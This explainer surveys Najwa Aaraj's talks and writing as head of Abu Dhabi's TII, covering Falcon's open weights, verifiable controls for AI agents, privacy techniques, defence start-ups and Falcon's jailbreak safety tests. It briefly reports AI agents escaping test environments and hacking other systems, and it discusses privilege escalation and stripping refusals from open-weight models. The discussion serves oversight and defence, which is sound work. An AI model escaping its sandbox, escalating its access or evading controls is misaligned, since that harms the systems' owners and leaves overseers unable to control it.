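# Najwa Aaraj's public statements on responsible AI: talks and interviews

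## Who is Najwa Aaraj, and where has she spoken about AI?

Najwa Aaraj is a cryptographer who has been chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi since May 2024. TII is a state-funded applied research institute, and its most visible product is Falcon, a family of AI models that anyone can download. In that role, Aaraj talks about AI at conferences and in the business and technology press. "I'm not an AI expert, I'm a security expert," she told Fast Company Middle East around mid-2025 in the interview *How TII is driving strategic sovereignty through AI and advanced technologies*.

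Aaraj took her first degree, in computer and communication engineering, at the American University of Beirut, and went to Princeton intending to design chips. She changed her plans because people were breaking into Diebold voting machines around the 2004 US elections, she recalled in AWS's *Global Tech Leadership* (2025), a podcast from Amazon's cloud-computing business. She spent a week reading about the field and moved her doctorate to applied cryptography and the security of embedded systems, the computers inside other devices. She held research posts at NEC, IBM and Intel. At Intel she worked on Trusted Platform Modules, chips that store cryptographic keys and help a computer prove which software it is running, according to her official biography, TII's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj*. She now expresses a similar idea about AI agents.

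She joined the consultancy Booz & Company to gain management experience. While advising a UAE government body, she met Faisal Al Bannai, the founder of a cybersecurity company called DarkMatter, and became one of its first employees. Inc. Arabia's magazine profile *Rooted In Resolve* (2025) traces TII to conversations the two had at DarkMatter about a national research organisation. Aaraj helped set up the institute and was its chief researcher for cryptography and for autonomous robotics before becoming its chief executive. She had not wanted the top job, because she thought it would mean giving up technical work. She also runs QuantumGate, a company that sells protection against future quantum computers, and sits on the board of Abu Dhabi Ship Building.

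### The institute and its models

TII opened in May 2020 under the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body whose secretary general is Al Bannai. It has two sister organisations. ASPIRE brings in problems from industry for TII's researchers to work on, and VentureOne turns the results into businesses such as QuantumGate. TII has about 90% of the council's resources, according to Fast Company Middle East.

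Aaraj describes a "push-and-pull approach", in which TII's staff sometimes offer a client existing technology and adapt it to the client's needs, and sometimes take on a problem that is new to the institute. Her example of the second was a set of robot software that TII reworked for a client's incident response. Nabat AI began in the laboratory and became a company, launched by VentureOne. Its software analyses soil, tides, satellite images and laser scans to find good places for mangroves, and drones then sow the seeds and monitor the plants.

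Aaraj told Fast Company Middle East that companies had industrialised more than 20 of over 100 TII projects, which she considers a high rate. She did not define "industrialised", and she said in the same interview that some of TII's technologies are not public, so outsiders cannot check the count.

Falcon predates Aaraj's time in charge, so she inherited the open-release policy she defends. Capacity ME's *Inside Falcon* dates the first model to March 2023 and describes it as a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next, trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Aaraj, speaking from memory on the AWS podcast, put the open release in April or May of that year. She credited Al Bannai with both investing in language models and deciding to release Falcon openly, and said she was "just here passing the message of our leader".

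TII expanded the family in December 2024 with Falcon 3, which included small models that work in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. By February 2026, when Computer Weekly published *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, TII had also added Falcon-H1 Arabic and a compact reasoning model, Falcon H1R 7B. The "7B" stands for seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine a model's answers.

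"Open-weight" is a safer term for these models than "open source", which Aaraj and most journalists use. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, but a strictly open-source model must also meet other conditions, such as having a licence without restrictions. Aaraj also often speaks about sovereignty. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without a foreign supplier's permission.

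### Where she has spoken

Her two best-documented conference talks were seven months apart. On 25 November 2025 she gave a keynote in Paris at Adopt AI, a business summit run by the consultancy Artefact, which says 20,000 people attended. Artefact's programme, *All Stages*, lists it as a fifteen-minute talk on the CEO Stage titled "Embodied, safe, secure: the next chapter of AI". Artefact's *Report & Replays* (2025) summarises the talk and links to the video.

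The other was a keynote on "Trustworthy AI with Confidential Computing" on 23 June 2026 at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), a specialist event in her own field. Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it, when ordinary encryption no longer covers it. Converge Digest's *Inside the Confidential Computing Summit* (2026) places the event in San Francisco. Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026 Schedule Showcases Next Era of AI Sovereignty* lists her alongside keynote speakers from AMD, Google and Microsoft. A few hours before her slot, Fortune published a commentary under her name, Aaraj's *Technology Innovation Institute* (2026), on how companies can verify what their AI agents have done.

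Several terms recur in these talks. "Responsible AI", the broadest, means building and using AI safely, fairly and accountably, though speakers differ on what that includes. Agentic AI systems take actions by themselves, using data, software and networks, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. Embodied AI acts in the physical world through a robot, a drone or a vehicle. Human oversight means that people approve what a system does, supervise it or can stop it.

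In an interview of almost half an hour on the AWS podcast, Aaraj described the uses she sees for AI inside a research institute. She began with procurement, personnel, legal work and finance as the obvious places to save effort. For researchers, she mentioned tools that summarise new work and new companies around the world, and tools that review source code. The most interesting use came from her own field, cryptography, where TII was exploring whether neural networks could find weaknesses in algorithms, such as "differential traits". In a good cipher, a small change to the input should alter the output in a way that looks random. If certain changes produce certain output differences more often than chance allows, an attacker can use that pattern to begin an attack. She presented this work as exploratory and reported no results.

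She also talks about AI and the environment. On the podcast she listed mangrove restoration, work on underwater ecosystems, new materials and energy management. She acknowledged to Fast Company Middle East that large language models need a great deal of computing power, but said that models had become smaller and more efficient within two years, and that TII was looking at chips and networks that imitate the brain more closely. Around January 2025 she gave Sal Jafar of ESG Mena an interview entirely about AI and sustainability. The only written record of it is Elhadary's one-sentence description in *AI and Sustainability*.

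TECHMGZN's *Honoring A Trailblazer In Advanced Technologies*, an interview for International Women's Day in March 2025, is mostly about quantum technology. Aaraj said that quantum algorithms speed up the training of AI models and that AI helps develop encryption that can withstand quantum attacks. She made both claims in the present tense but cited no results to support them. When the interviewer asked for a recent interdisciplinary project, she chose a quantum-inspired simulation of airflow and did not mention AI.

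| Date | Event or outlet | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AWS podcast | Interview with transcript | Career, Falcon, AI inside TII, talent |
| About January 2025 | ESG Mena | Interview; only a description remains in writing | AI and sustainability |
| March 2025 | TECHMGZN | Questions and answers | Quantum technology, security, some AI |
| Mid-2025 | Fast Company Middle East | Interview, partly in paraphrase | TII's strategy, sovereignty, AI agents |
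| September 2025 | Inc. Arabia | Magazine profile | Career and leadership |
| 25 November 2025 | Adopt AI, Paris | Keynote | Embodied AI, safety and security |
| January 2026 | Davos | Partnership agreement | Cooperation with a Western partner |
| February 2026 | Computer Weekly | Interview | Falcon, openness, Arabic |
| 23 June 2026 | Confidential Computing Summit, San Francisco | Keynote | Trustworthy AI |
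| 23 June 2026 | Fortune | Signed commentary | Evidence of what AI agents do |

A search under her name turns up no television interview and no talk at GITEX, Dubai's yearly technology fair, in 2024 or 2025, at a World Economic Forum session in Davos, or at the New Delhi AI summit in 2026. The closest result is a profile of her on Inc. Arabia's page of GITEX coverage. World Utilities Congress' *Dr. Najwa Aaraj* is a biography without a talk, and her official biography at TII lists papers, patents and prizes but no speeches. She told TECHMGZN about a trip to Paris in early 2025, but it was for the opening of the International Year of Quantum Science and Technology, not the AI Action Summit that France held that February.

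### How far to trust each kind of record

The AWS transcript is the best of these sources for Aaraj's exact words. It keeps her hesitations and her "if I'm not mistaken", so a reader can see where she is sure and where she is guessing. It is a poor test of her views, though, because the interviewer's employer does business with her. Amazon announced a collaboration to bring Falcon to AWS in May 2025, and Aaraj had already named AWS as one of TII's research partners on the podcast. The host, Tanuja Randery, called Falcon "groundbreaking", did not challenge anything Aaraj said, and asked nothing about Falcon's weaknesses or TII's defence work. She also introduced Aaraj as the first female professor at Abu Dhabi's AI university, but TII's biography lists her as an adjunct professor.

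With a journalist's interview it matters a good deal which sentences stand in quotation marks. Fast Company Middle East alternates between quotation and paraphrase, and the paraphrase has slips in it. Nabat AI appears as "Novat AI", and one sentence refers to "AI agents like DeepSeek", although DeepSeek is a Chinese developer known for its language models. Whether Aaraj misspoke or the writer misunderstood, nobody can tell from the article, so it would be unfair to hold her to the wording. Computer Weekly's article has a different problem. Her quotations in it are short and general, and the bolder claims around them, such as the contrast between TII and large firms that are closing off their best models, are the journalist's. (A caption also moves TII to Dubai.)

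Press-release quotations are weaker evidence of what Aaraj thinks, because several people usually work on them. When CXO Insight Middle East reported the launch of Falcon 3, it carried a generic statement from her crediting "pioneering research" and "top-tier talent". Such quotations do show what TII wanted to emphasize at the time, and a less formal source sometimes supports them. In Amazon's May 2025 announcement, her quotation emphasizes privacy-preserving machine learning, meaning methods that train or run a model without exposing the data. She had told Randery less formally four months earlier that this was high on the year's roadmap, so the quotation probably does reflect her own priorities.

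A programme abstract is weaker still as evidence of what a speaker said, because the organisers publish it before the talk. Artefact's programme is a good source for the title, time and stage of Aaraj's talk in Paris, but it describes the content in the future tense (she "will explore" the move of AI into robots). The summary Artefact published after the event is better because it gives her argument point by point, though it has only one direct quotation and some apparent mishearings, such as "word models" for what must be world models (AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change). The video is the best source for her exact wording.

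The San Francisco keynote is much less well documented. The record consists of its title, its time and a recap by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which paraphrases one point she made about hardware and sovereignty. The Fortune commentary from the same day is therefore a better guide to what she was arguing that week. A signed article is a considered statement, and she is responsible for all of it even if a press office helped draft it. The article is also advocacy. Near the end, she urges companies to build AI systems whose cryptography they can update as quantum computers improve, which is close to what QuantumGate sells. The author's note at the top gives her post at TII but does not mention QuantumGate.

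## What does she mean by responsible AI?

Aaraj rarely defines "responsible AI". Judging by what she recommends, she mostly means secure AI: systems that can access only what they need and whose actions outsiders can check. In a mid-2025 interview with Fast Company Middle East, Aaraj, who describes herself as a security expert, explained what worries her about agents. With an agent, she said, "you're dealing with systems that are already capable of making decisions independently". The agent also has access to its owner's data, machines and networks. She expected "serious challenges with agentic AI" without the right controls.

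Later events have supported her warning. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

### Treating an agent like a member of staff

Aaraj listed her safeguards without explaining them. An invented example, not one of hers, shows how they work. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. It reads suppliers' emails, compares each invoice with the purchase order, and sends the payment through the accounting software.

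Identity and access management starts with giving the agent its own account rather than an accountant's login. If a payment looks odd, the company can then tell that the agent made it and can block the agent without locking out the accountant. Authorisation determines what that account may do. Here it may read purchase orders and pay known suppliers up to €5,000, but it may not change a supplier's bank details, and a person must approve any payment above the limit.

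Privilege escalation means gaining more access than the company granted. The agent might find an administrator's password in an old email and use it to finish a job that its own account isn't allowed to do. An attacker who had tricked the agent might make it do the same. To prevent this, the company can store passwords where the agent can't read them and issue credentials that expire within minutes. Vulnerability assessment means looking for flaws in the surrounding software. If the program that opens PDF invoices has a bug, a criminal could take over the machine by emailing a malicious invoice, and would then have whatever access the agent has.

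These controls don't improve the agent's judgement. If a known supplier bills €4,900 twice for one delivery, the agent can pay both bills even when every control works. But the controls do cap the loss, whether or not the model works as intended.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a research paper from November 2026, gives this approach some experimental support. It proposes giving each agent its own verifiable identity, narrow permissions and an audit trail, with the checks outside the language model. The researchers ran 14 attack scenarios on agents built on five models. Some models rejected attacks that others carried out, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's own refusals. The design also includes attestation, a check that the agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions. In the tests, attestation stopped every attempt to swap the model or alter its instructions.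 However, the researchers were testing their own design, and attestation cannot show that the approved model will act sensibly.

### From permission to proof

By June 2026 Aaraj was asking for more than good access controls. In her Fortune commentary, she called agents "non-human insiders" that have no intent but can accumulate privileges and spread errors at machine speed. Her example is a finance agent that can update supplier records and route payments. Company policy may restrict the agent to approved records and tools, but that doesn't prove it complied, and logs are often partial or scattered. She wants the company to be able to show which version of the model was running, what data it reached, and whether the required approvals came before it acted. She also wants auditors and regulators to be able to confirm this without taking the vendor's word.

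One of the tools Aaraj proposes is hardware attestation. In a typical scheme, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. The Trusted Platform Modules she worked on at Intel do something similar for ordinary computers.

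TII has a commercial interest in the idea. In May 2026 OPAQUE, a San Francisco company, bought cryptographic technology from the institute, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi's TII finalises landmark first sale of cryptographic AI technologies* (2026). On 23 June, the day Fortune published her commentary, OPAQUE launched a product for producing cryptographic proof of how AI systems operate. TII (2026) announced the next day that it was a founding partner and had supplied the product's protection against quantum computers. Her argument is still reasonable, but the commentary does not mention OPAQUE, so Fortune's readers could not know from it that her institute was helping to sell the remedy.

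She also wrote there that no vendor should be the sole authority on trust, and TII has since acted on that. In August 2026 TII (2026) joined AMD, Intel and OPAQUE as a founding collaborator in TRACE, an open standard for evidence of what an AI system ran and under which policies. Arabian Reseller quoted her on the launch: "Evidence that cannot be independently verified is not evidence". The Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open technology projects, is to govern the standard.

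### Keeping the data private

Privacy is the other part of her account of security. In Amazon's May 2025 announcement, she called privacy-preserving machine learning a key part of TII's mission, with "novel frameworks that protect data throughout the AI lifecycle". TII and AWS said they would research two ways to train or run a model without exposing the data.

With fully homomorphic encryption, the owner encrypts the data, someone else computes on the encrypted version, and only the owner can decrypt the result. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, the other party can turn them into an encryption of a + b or of a × b without learning a or b. "Fully" means the other party can do both operations any number of times, which in principle is enough to train a model.

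Multi-party computation splits the data instead. Suppose a health ministry wants the total number of patients with a rare disease at two hospitals, and neither hospital wants to disclose its own figure. One has 120 patients and the other has 80. The first hospital splits its figure into 500 and −380, and the second splits its own into −210 and 290. Each sends one piece to server A and the other to server B. Server A adds 500 and −210 to get 290, and server B adds −380 and 290 to get −90. The ministry adds those two results and gets 200, the right total. As long as the servers do not pool what they hold, neither can work out a hospital's figure. (Real systems draw the pieces at random from a fixed range, so that one piece alone reveals nothing.)

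Both methods are much slower than computing on readable data, and training a large model takes an enormous number of operations. Still, TII has turned this research into something it can sell. The technology that OPAQUE bought includes confidential model training with both methods, and Amazon also announced that PetalGuard, a TII privacy product, would be offered on the AWS marketplace. The methods protect the people and companies whose data is used in training, but they don't affect what anyone does with the finished model.

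### Robots and the defence start-ups

Aaraj's Paris keynote of November 2025 extended the argument from software to robots and humanoids. According to the abstract, Artefact's *TII visionary Keynote* (2025), AI's move into these machines raises the stakes for how people design, deploy and govern it, and she was to explain why safety and security "must anchor the next wave of AI".

The abstract treats safety and security as one problem, but the difference matters for robots. A robot is secure if an attacker cannot take it over, and safe if it does not hurt anyone while working as its makers intended. A warehouse robot with perfect cryptography can still injure someone. Her comments to Fast Company Middle East suggest why she might treat the two as one. She said that the brain of a drone is the software on its chips, which navigates, recognises faces and makes the decisions, and that the hardware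 matters less. On that view, a robot is an agent with a body, and the controls for agents also apply to robots.

TII's robotics research already has military uses. On 18 June 2026, during the Eurosatory defence fair in Paris, the institute presented three start-ups built on its technology. TACTICAAI combines satellite images, maps, video and sensor data to help commanders see what to do next. SIRBAI coordinates fleets of autonomous machines, and CENTAURE.AI uses an organisation's existing cameras and sensors to detect threats. In TII's press release, *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026), Aaraj described the systems as "designed to recommend and coordinate, while keeping human judgement at the centre", and TII wrote at the end that "the human decides".

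The start-ups' own staff describe something looser. Dario Albani, SIRBAI's chief technology officer, said in the same release that the system handles coordination at machine speed, so that operators can "supervise the mission rather than micromanage it". People set the intent and keep oversight throughout. That is a sensible design, but it means the software makes many of the smaller decisions and a person steps in when something looks wrong. CENTAURE.AI departs further from the slogan, since TII describes it as "recommending or executing response actions", and when it executes one, the human may have decided only to switch the software on.

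In a hypothetical fleet where one operator supervises 50 drones and each changes its course or task every ten seconds, the drones make 300 decisions a minute. That is five a second, more than anyone can weigh. An operator who had to approve each one would either slow the fleet drastically or click "yes" without looking.

Aaraj argues against requiring human approval at every step. In Fortune, five days after the Eurosatory release, she wrote that "no enterprise can station a person in front of every action" and still get the productivity it wanted from the agent. She would keep human review for sensitive moments and otherwise let the system run within enforceable limits. Oreskovic (2026) raised a related difficulty in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*: agents produce more and more, and people have yet to work out how to verify it all.

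However, people do not trust machines left on their own. Hale (2026), in *Many companies are struggling to fully trust AI at work*, reported that distrust is greatest where no human takes part. Hale was writing about business software, as were Aaraj and Oreskovic, but the case for involving a human is surely stronger in defence, because a strike cannot be undone, whereas money paid in error can usually be recovered. A person may also know something that the sensors miss, and a court can hold that person responsible.

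At 300 decisions a minute, an operator can probably only supervise. It then matters which actions the system cannot take until a person agrees, and how fast that person can stop it. In its release, TII promises human control of "critical" decisions but does not list them or say whether a SIRBAI fleet could carry weapons. In Fortune, Aaraj named defence organisations among the users who will most need evidence that a system stayed within its limits. For these three products, TII has so far offered the kind of assurance that she finds insufficient elsewhere.

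### The Seoul commitments and Falcon's safety tests

TII was also one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Aaraj, who had become chief executive that month, was in Seoul. In her statement, she called for keeping "trustworthiness and safety at the core of the technology's development" and repeated TII's commitment to releasing its language models openly.

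*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is voluntary but fairly specific. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework should set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep a model below its threshold, the company will not develop or deploy it. Signatories also promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses. Checks before release matter especially for developers such as TII that release open-weight models, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

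TII does not appear to have published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A copy from December 2025 includes TII among six signatories without a framework, along with Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A search under TII's name in December 2026 also found none. The other signatory from the UAE, the Abu Dhabi company G42, published a framework with capability thresholds and provisions for outside oversight.

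The small size of recent Falcon models is a weak excuse for TII publishing nothing, because TII signed a document that called for a framework from each company by a set date, and METR offers an example framework for developers below the frontier. TII could argue that it had nothing to report because the commitments cover only "frontier" models, which they define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. TII's *Falcon-H1R* (2026) presents Falcon H1R 7B as a rival to models two to seven times its size, not to the largest systems.

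A framework would not prove much by itself, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice in the group would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

TII has published some safety tests. For the H1R paper, TII researchers gave the model 81,970 prompts from public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They used Llama Guard, an automatic classifier from Meta, to judge the results.

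| What the classifier judged | Share rated safe |
|---|---|
| Final answers, all prompts | 98.19% |
| Reasoning before the answer, all prompts | 92.60% |
| Final answers, 50 jailbreak prompts from one collection | 90% |
| Reasoning, the same 50 prompts | 80% |

The overall score for answers is high, but the classifier still rated roughly 1,500 of them unsafe. The researchers attribute the lower score on reasoning to the model having to reason about a harmful request before refusing it, which sets off the classifier. This is plausible for many cases, but it is less reassuring if the reasoning contains usable instructions, because a refusal at the end does not remove them. The researchers suggest that organisations may prefer to show users only the final answer, but anyone who downloads and runs Falcon can also read the reasoning.

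These tests also measure whether the model refuses, whereas the Seoul commitments concern severe risks. To assess those risks, TII would have to test what Falcon could help a determined person do, for instance in a cyberattack, after that person had retrained it to stop refusing. The paper reports no such test. Aaraj told Fast Company Middle East that Falcon strengthens research on safety, ethics and bias, and outsiders can run the missing tests because the model's weights are open, but TII would then be relying on them to do so.

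TII relies partly on its licence to deal with misuse after release. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 forbids breaking the law, exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings", spreading falsehoods to harm people, and harassing others. TII could invoke these terms against a company that misused the model openly, but they would do little against someone running a private copy. Aaraj's objection to relying on policies for agents applies here too.

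Signing at Seoul is also the closest she comes to the subject of catastrophic risk. She does not say in her interview with Fast Company Middle East, her Fortune commentary or her statements for Seoul, Amazon, Eurosatory and TRACE whether she thinks people could lose control of advanced AI, or whether AI could cause a catastrophe. She may have done so elsewhere. Her remark in Fortune that agents "have no intent" is the nearest thing to a clue. Many researchers who worry about loss of control fear that a capable system could pursue goals its makers did not choose, and would work around the limits they set. Aaraj writes about agents that accumulate access and make mistakes quickly. Her safeguards would also be of some use against the kind of system those researchers fear, provided it could not find a flaw in them.

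## Why does she favour both open models and national control?

Aaraj wants the UAE to own its most important technologies, but the institute she runs makes its best-known technology freely available. She usually defends these two policies in separate answers and rarely explains how they fit together.

She defended openness most fully in the February 2026 interview with Computer Weekly, calling it "central to building AI that delivers national and global value" and saying that releasing Falcon supports "transparency, collaboration and accessibility, while encouraging responsible adoption". The journalist, without quoting her, adds the good argument that open release lets a large community test the models, which makes them more robust over time.

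She was more specific in mid-2025, when she told Fast Company Middle East that Falcon "reinforces AI safety, ethics, and bias reduction research". She didn't explain how, but access to a model's weights helps such research in well-known ways. Researchers who have the weights can measure what happens inside the model, retrain it on different data to see whether a bias shrinks, and repeat the experiment on the same model years later. If they can only use a model through a company's website, they see only its answers, and the company may replace the model during the study. The Falcon Foundation, which supports work on the models, also gives outside academics money and computing power. According to the GFCC, a network of competitiveness councils, one of the foundation's projects uses Falcon for DNA sequencing and involves universities in the United States, Canada and China.

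Aaraj favours national control because export controls, cost or limited access could put some foreign technology out of the UAE's reach, according to Fast Company Middle East's paraphrase of her reasons. She also listed the questions TII asks when it chooses projects, including "What will give you a strategic advantage?"

### Where the two fit and where they don't

By releasing Falcon's weights, TII gives other countries some of the independence that Aaraj wants for the UAE. For example, a health ministry in another country could download Falcon, install it on its own servers and train it further on its own documents. Its copy would keep working even if TII closed or the UAE fell out with that country. If the ministry rented a closed model over the internet instead, the supplier could cut off its access.

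This doesn't explain what the UAE gains from openness. TII would control Falcon's weights even if it had never released them, so the national benefit has to come from something else, such as reputation, outside testers or researchers who want to work on a model the world uses. Hakim Hacid, who leads TII's AI research, said in Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that sharing models, benchmarks and research builds trust and attracts talent. He also made a more political argument in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case*, telling Combs (2024) that AI "shouldn't be controlled by a handful of people".

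A country that only downloads open models depends on foreigners continuing to publish them. This is the best argument for the UAE paying to develop Falcon instead of relying on American or Chinese weights for its independence. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads TII's parent council, came close to making this argument in October 2026, when he said that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities.

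The two aims conflict when a technology gives its owner an advantage. Rivals can download Falcon too, so any lead the model itself gives the UAE disappears on release. TII seems to deal with this by choosing which technologies to release. It publishes language models but sells its cryptographic technology, and Aaraj told Fast Company Middle East that it had achieved many sovereign technologies, "whether they're public or not, that's another story". This policy is coherent if the lasting advantage from Falcon is having people who can build the next one. But she hasn't said publicly how TII decides what to release, and her question about strategic advantage is, if anything, a reason to keep a really good model private.

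### What the licence allows

Falcon's licence terms have changed several times. The first licence, from TII (2023), required commercial users to pay royalties. TII then released Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It wrote its own terms for the much larger Falcon 180B. According to Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute*, these terms did not meet the open-source standard. Under them, a company offering the model as a hosted service might need a separate licence.

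The current general licence (TII, 2024) dates from December 2024, seven months after Aaraj took over. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute Falcon for free, including commercially, and its copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable. But users who announce a model built on Falcon must credit TII, and anyone who passes Falcon on must impose TII's acceptable use policy on the next user.

Because of that policy, the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on what people may use software for. Falcon's restrictions are mild but vague. Read literally, the ban on exploiting or harming "living beings" covers fishing and pest control. TII may also change the policy, and users must comply with the latest version. A foreign ministry running Falcon is technically independent, because TII cannot switch off its copy, but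 its legal right to use the model depends partly on rules that an Abu Dhabi institute can rewrite. Aaraj would presumably not accept such terms for a technology the UAE considered strategic.

A second problem is the missing training code and data. Under the Initiative's definition for AI, developers should release their training code and describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build something equivalent. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in a catalogue that grades how open AI models are, assessed the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 in September 2025. It found downloadable weights and a detailed technical paper, but no training code and only a small sample of the base model's training data, and it classed the licence as "not an open license". TII's own licence similarly counts training datasets as part of a model's "source" form, and it states that TII initially releases its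 models in "object" form only.

Aaraj's claim about access holds up well, but her claim about transparency holds up only partly. Outsiders can examine the finished model but cannot fully check what went into it, which matters for the research on bias that she mentions.

### The argument for small models

Aaraj often defends Falcon by citing its efficiency. In her December 2024 statement on Falcon 3, in CXO Insight Middle East's *The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) launches Falcon 3* (2024), she praised its "enhanced efficiency" but did not discuss open source, which Al Bannai and Hacid addressed. By February 2026 she had linked efficiency to openness, telling Computer Weekly that compact models expand access to advanced AI "without sacrificing quality".

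Falcon H1R 7B, which TII released in January 2026, is her main example. At the common two bytes per parameter, its seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a single good graphics card. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and needs much more expensive hardware. Yet The Decoder reported that H1R averaged 49.5% across four benchmarks, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B at 46.2%.

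Part of the saving comes from the design. A standard transformer stores data on every earlier word and consults it for each new one, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. H1R combines this method with a "state-space" component, which carries forward a fixed-size summary. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* gives its top speed as 1,500 tokens a second on one chip handling 64 requests at once, or about 23 a second for each request. That is nearly twice the speed of a Qwen model of similar size. TII also has the model try several lines of reasoning on a problem and drops those with low confidence scores. Hacid said in TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* that this raises accuracy while generating less text.

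The Decoder warned that benchmark scores are only loosely related to performance in real use, especially for small models. Middle East AI News paraphrases Aaraj as saying that H1R gets near-perfect scores on benchmarks. If its average score is below 50%, that can be true of only some of the benchmarks.

Still, efficiency connects her two aims. Open weights are little use to a university or small government that can't afford the hardware to run them. Hacid told Capacity ME, "Not everyone has access to high-end GPUs", the specialised chips that run large models. He also pointed out that a robot can't wait for a distant data centre to reply before it acts.

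A model that needs little computing power to run can still need a great deal to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. TII trained Falcon 3 on 14 trillion tokens, so a seven-billion-parameter model would need 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ operations. A thousand high-end chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take 17 days. Hacid said in November 2026 that Falcon had shown advanced AI doesn't necessarily need enormous computing resources. He is right about running a model, but a country that wants to train its own still needs a large cluster of chips, which the UAE has to import.

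### Arabic as people speak it

The case for a national programme is strongest for Arabic models, because a foreign company has less reason to build them. Aaraj told Computer Weekly that Arabic is hard for AI because of its rich morphology (the way words change form) and the gap between Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and the dialects people speak. She said models trained mainly on English often miss nuance and context.

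Computer Weekly's own text says that TII trains its models "natively in Arabic". This is a simplification. According to TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), the researchers took the existing Falcon-H1 and trained it on about 300 billion tokens, divided almost equally between Arabic, English and other multilingual material. The mix worked well for general Arabic but less well for dialects:

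| Falcon-H1 Arabic model | Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | AraDice, a dialect test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | about 62% | around 50% |
| 7 billion | 71.7% | mid-50s |
| 34 billion | about 75% | around 53% |

The largest model scored higher on the leaderboard's tests than Meta's Llama 3.3, which has twice as many parameters. It did no better on dialects than the model a fifth of its size, so adding parameters evidently did not solve that problem. In November 2026, Hacid described the problem as a model that could recognise Emirati words without necessarily understanding what the speaker meant.

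TII responded with Falcon-Emirati, a seven-billion-parameter model released in October 2026. The researchers started from Falcon-H1 Arabic and added authentic Emirati content, texts in standard Arabic about Emirati heritage, and synthetic data based on purpose-built dialect resources. In Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report from the state news agency, Aaraj said that building sovereign AI requires models that understand language as people use it in daily life. TII launched a speech-recognition model alongside Falcon-Emirati, and Hacid suggested that together they could let residents speak to government offices in their own dialect.

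Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a benchmark that covers everyday Emirati expressions, figurative language, heritage and poetry. Al Bayan reported that the model beat every open Arabic and multilingual model in the comparison. But TII built both the model and the test, according to TII's *Alyah*. It may have had good reason to, since the researchers found that most existing benchmarks covered only standard Arabic. Still, the same institute decided what counts as understanding Emirati and then trained a model to do it. A test by outside speakers of the dialect, preferably including the leading closed models, would be more convincing.

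It is also unclear how open Falcon-Emirati is. The launch report lists only Falcon Chat, TII's own chat service, as a way to use the model and does not mention downloadable weights. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the model on Hugging Face, where TII publishes its other weights, so a download may exist or follow. Whether the weights can be downloaded matters a great deal for Aaraj's argument. TII's terms for its Falcon app grant a revocable licence and let it suspend users it believes have broken the rules. If Falcon-Emirati is available only on similar terms, an Emirati company building on it would depend on TII much as it would on a foreign supplier.

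TII also has competition at home. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported in October that Abu Dhabi's AI university and the company Inception42 had developed Jais 3, another system for Arabic dialects.

Falcon is no longer near the top among open models overall. Aaraj said in 2025 that it "consistently ranks among the top models in international benchmarks", and Falcon 3 led Hugging Face's leaderboard for models of its size when it came out. But by December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. TII's releases that year had at most 34 billion parameters, and TII mostly compared them with models of similar or moderately larger size. Falcon's claim to stand out now rests on its Arabic and its performance for its size.

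### The objection to releasing weights

Once people have downloaded Falcon, TII cannot block a user, fix a flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model, as a company that runs a closed model can. Hugging Face's page for *Falcon-H1R* showed about 20,000 downloads of that model's two versions in early 2026.

Safeguards are also hard to preserve once a model's weights are public. A developer makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its parameters. Someone who holds the weights can adjust them again, for example by training the model on harmful requests with full answers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises both problems and adds that people can use open-weight models where nobody is monitoring them.

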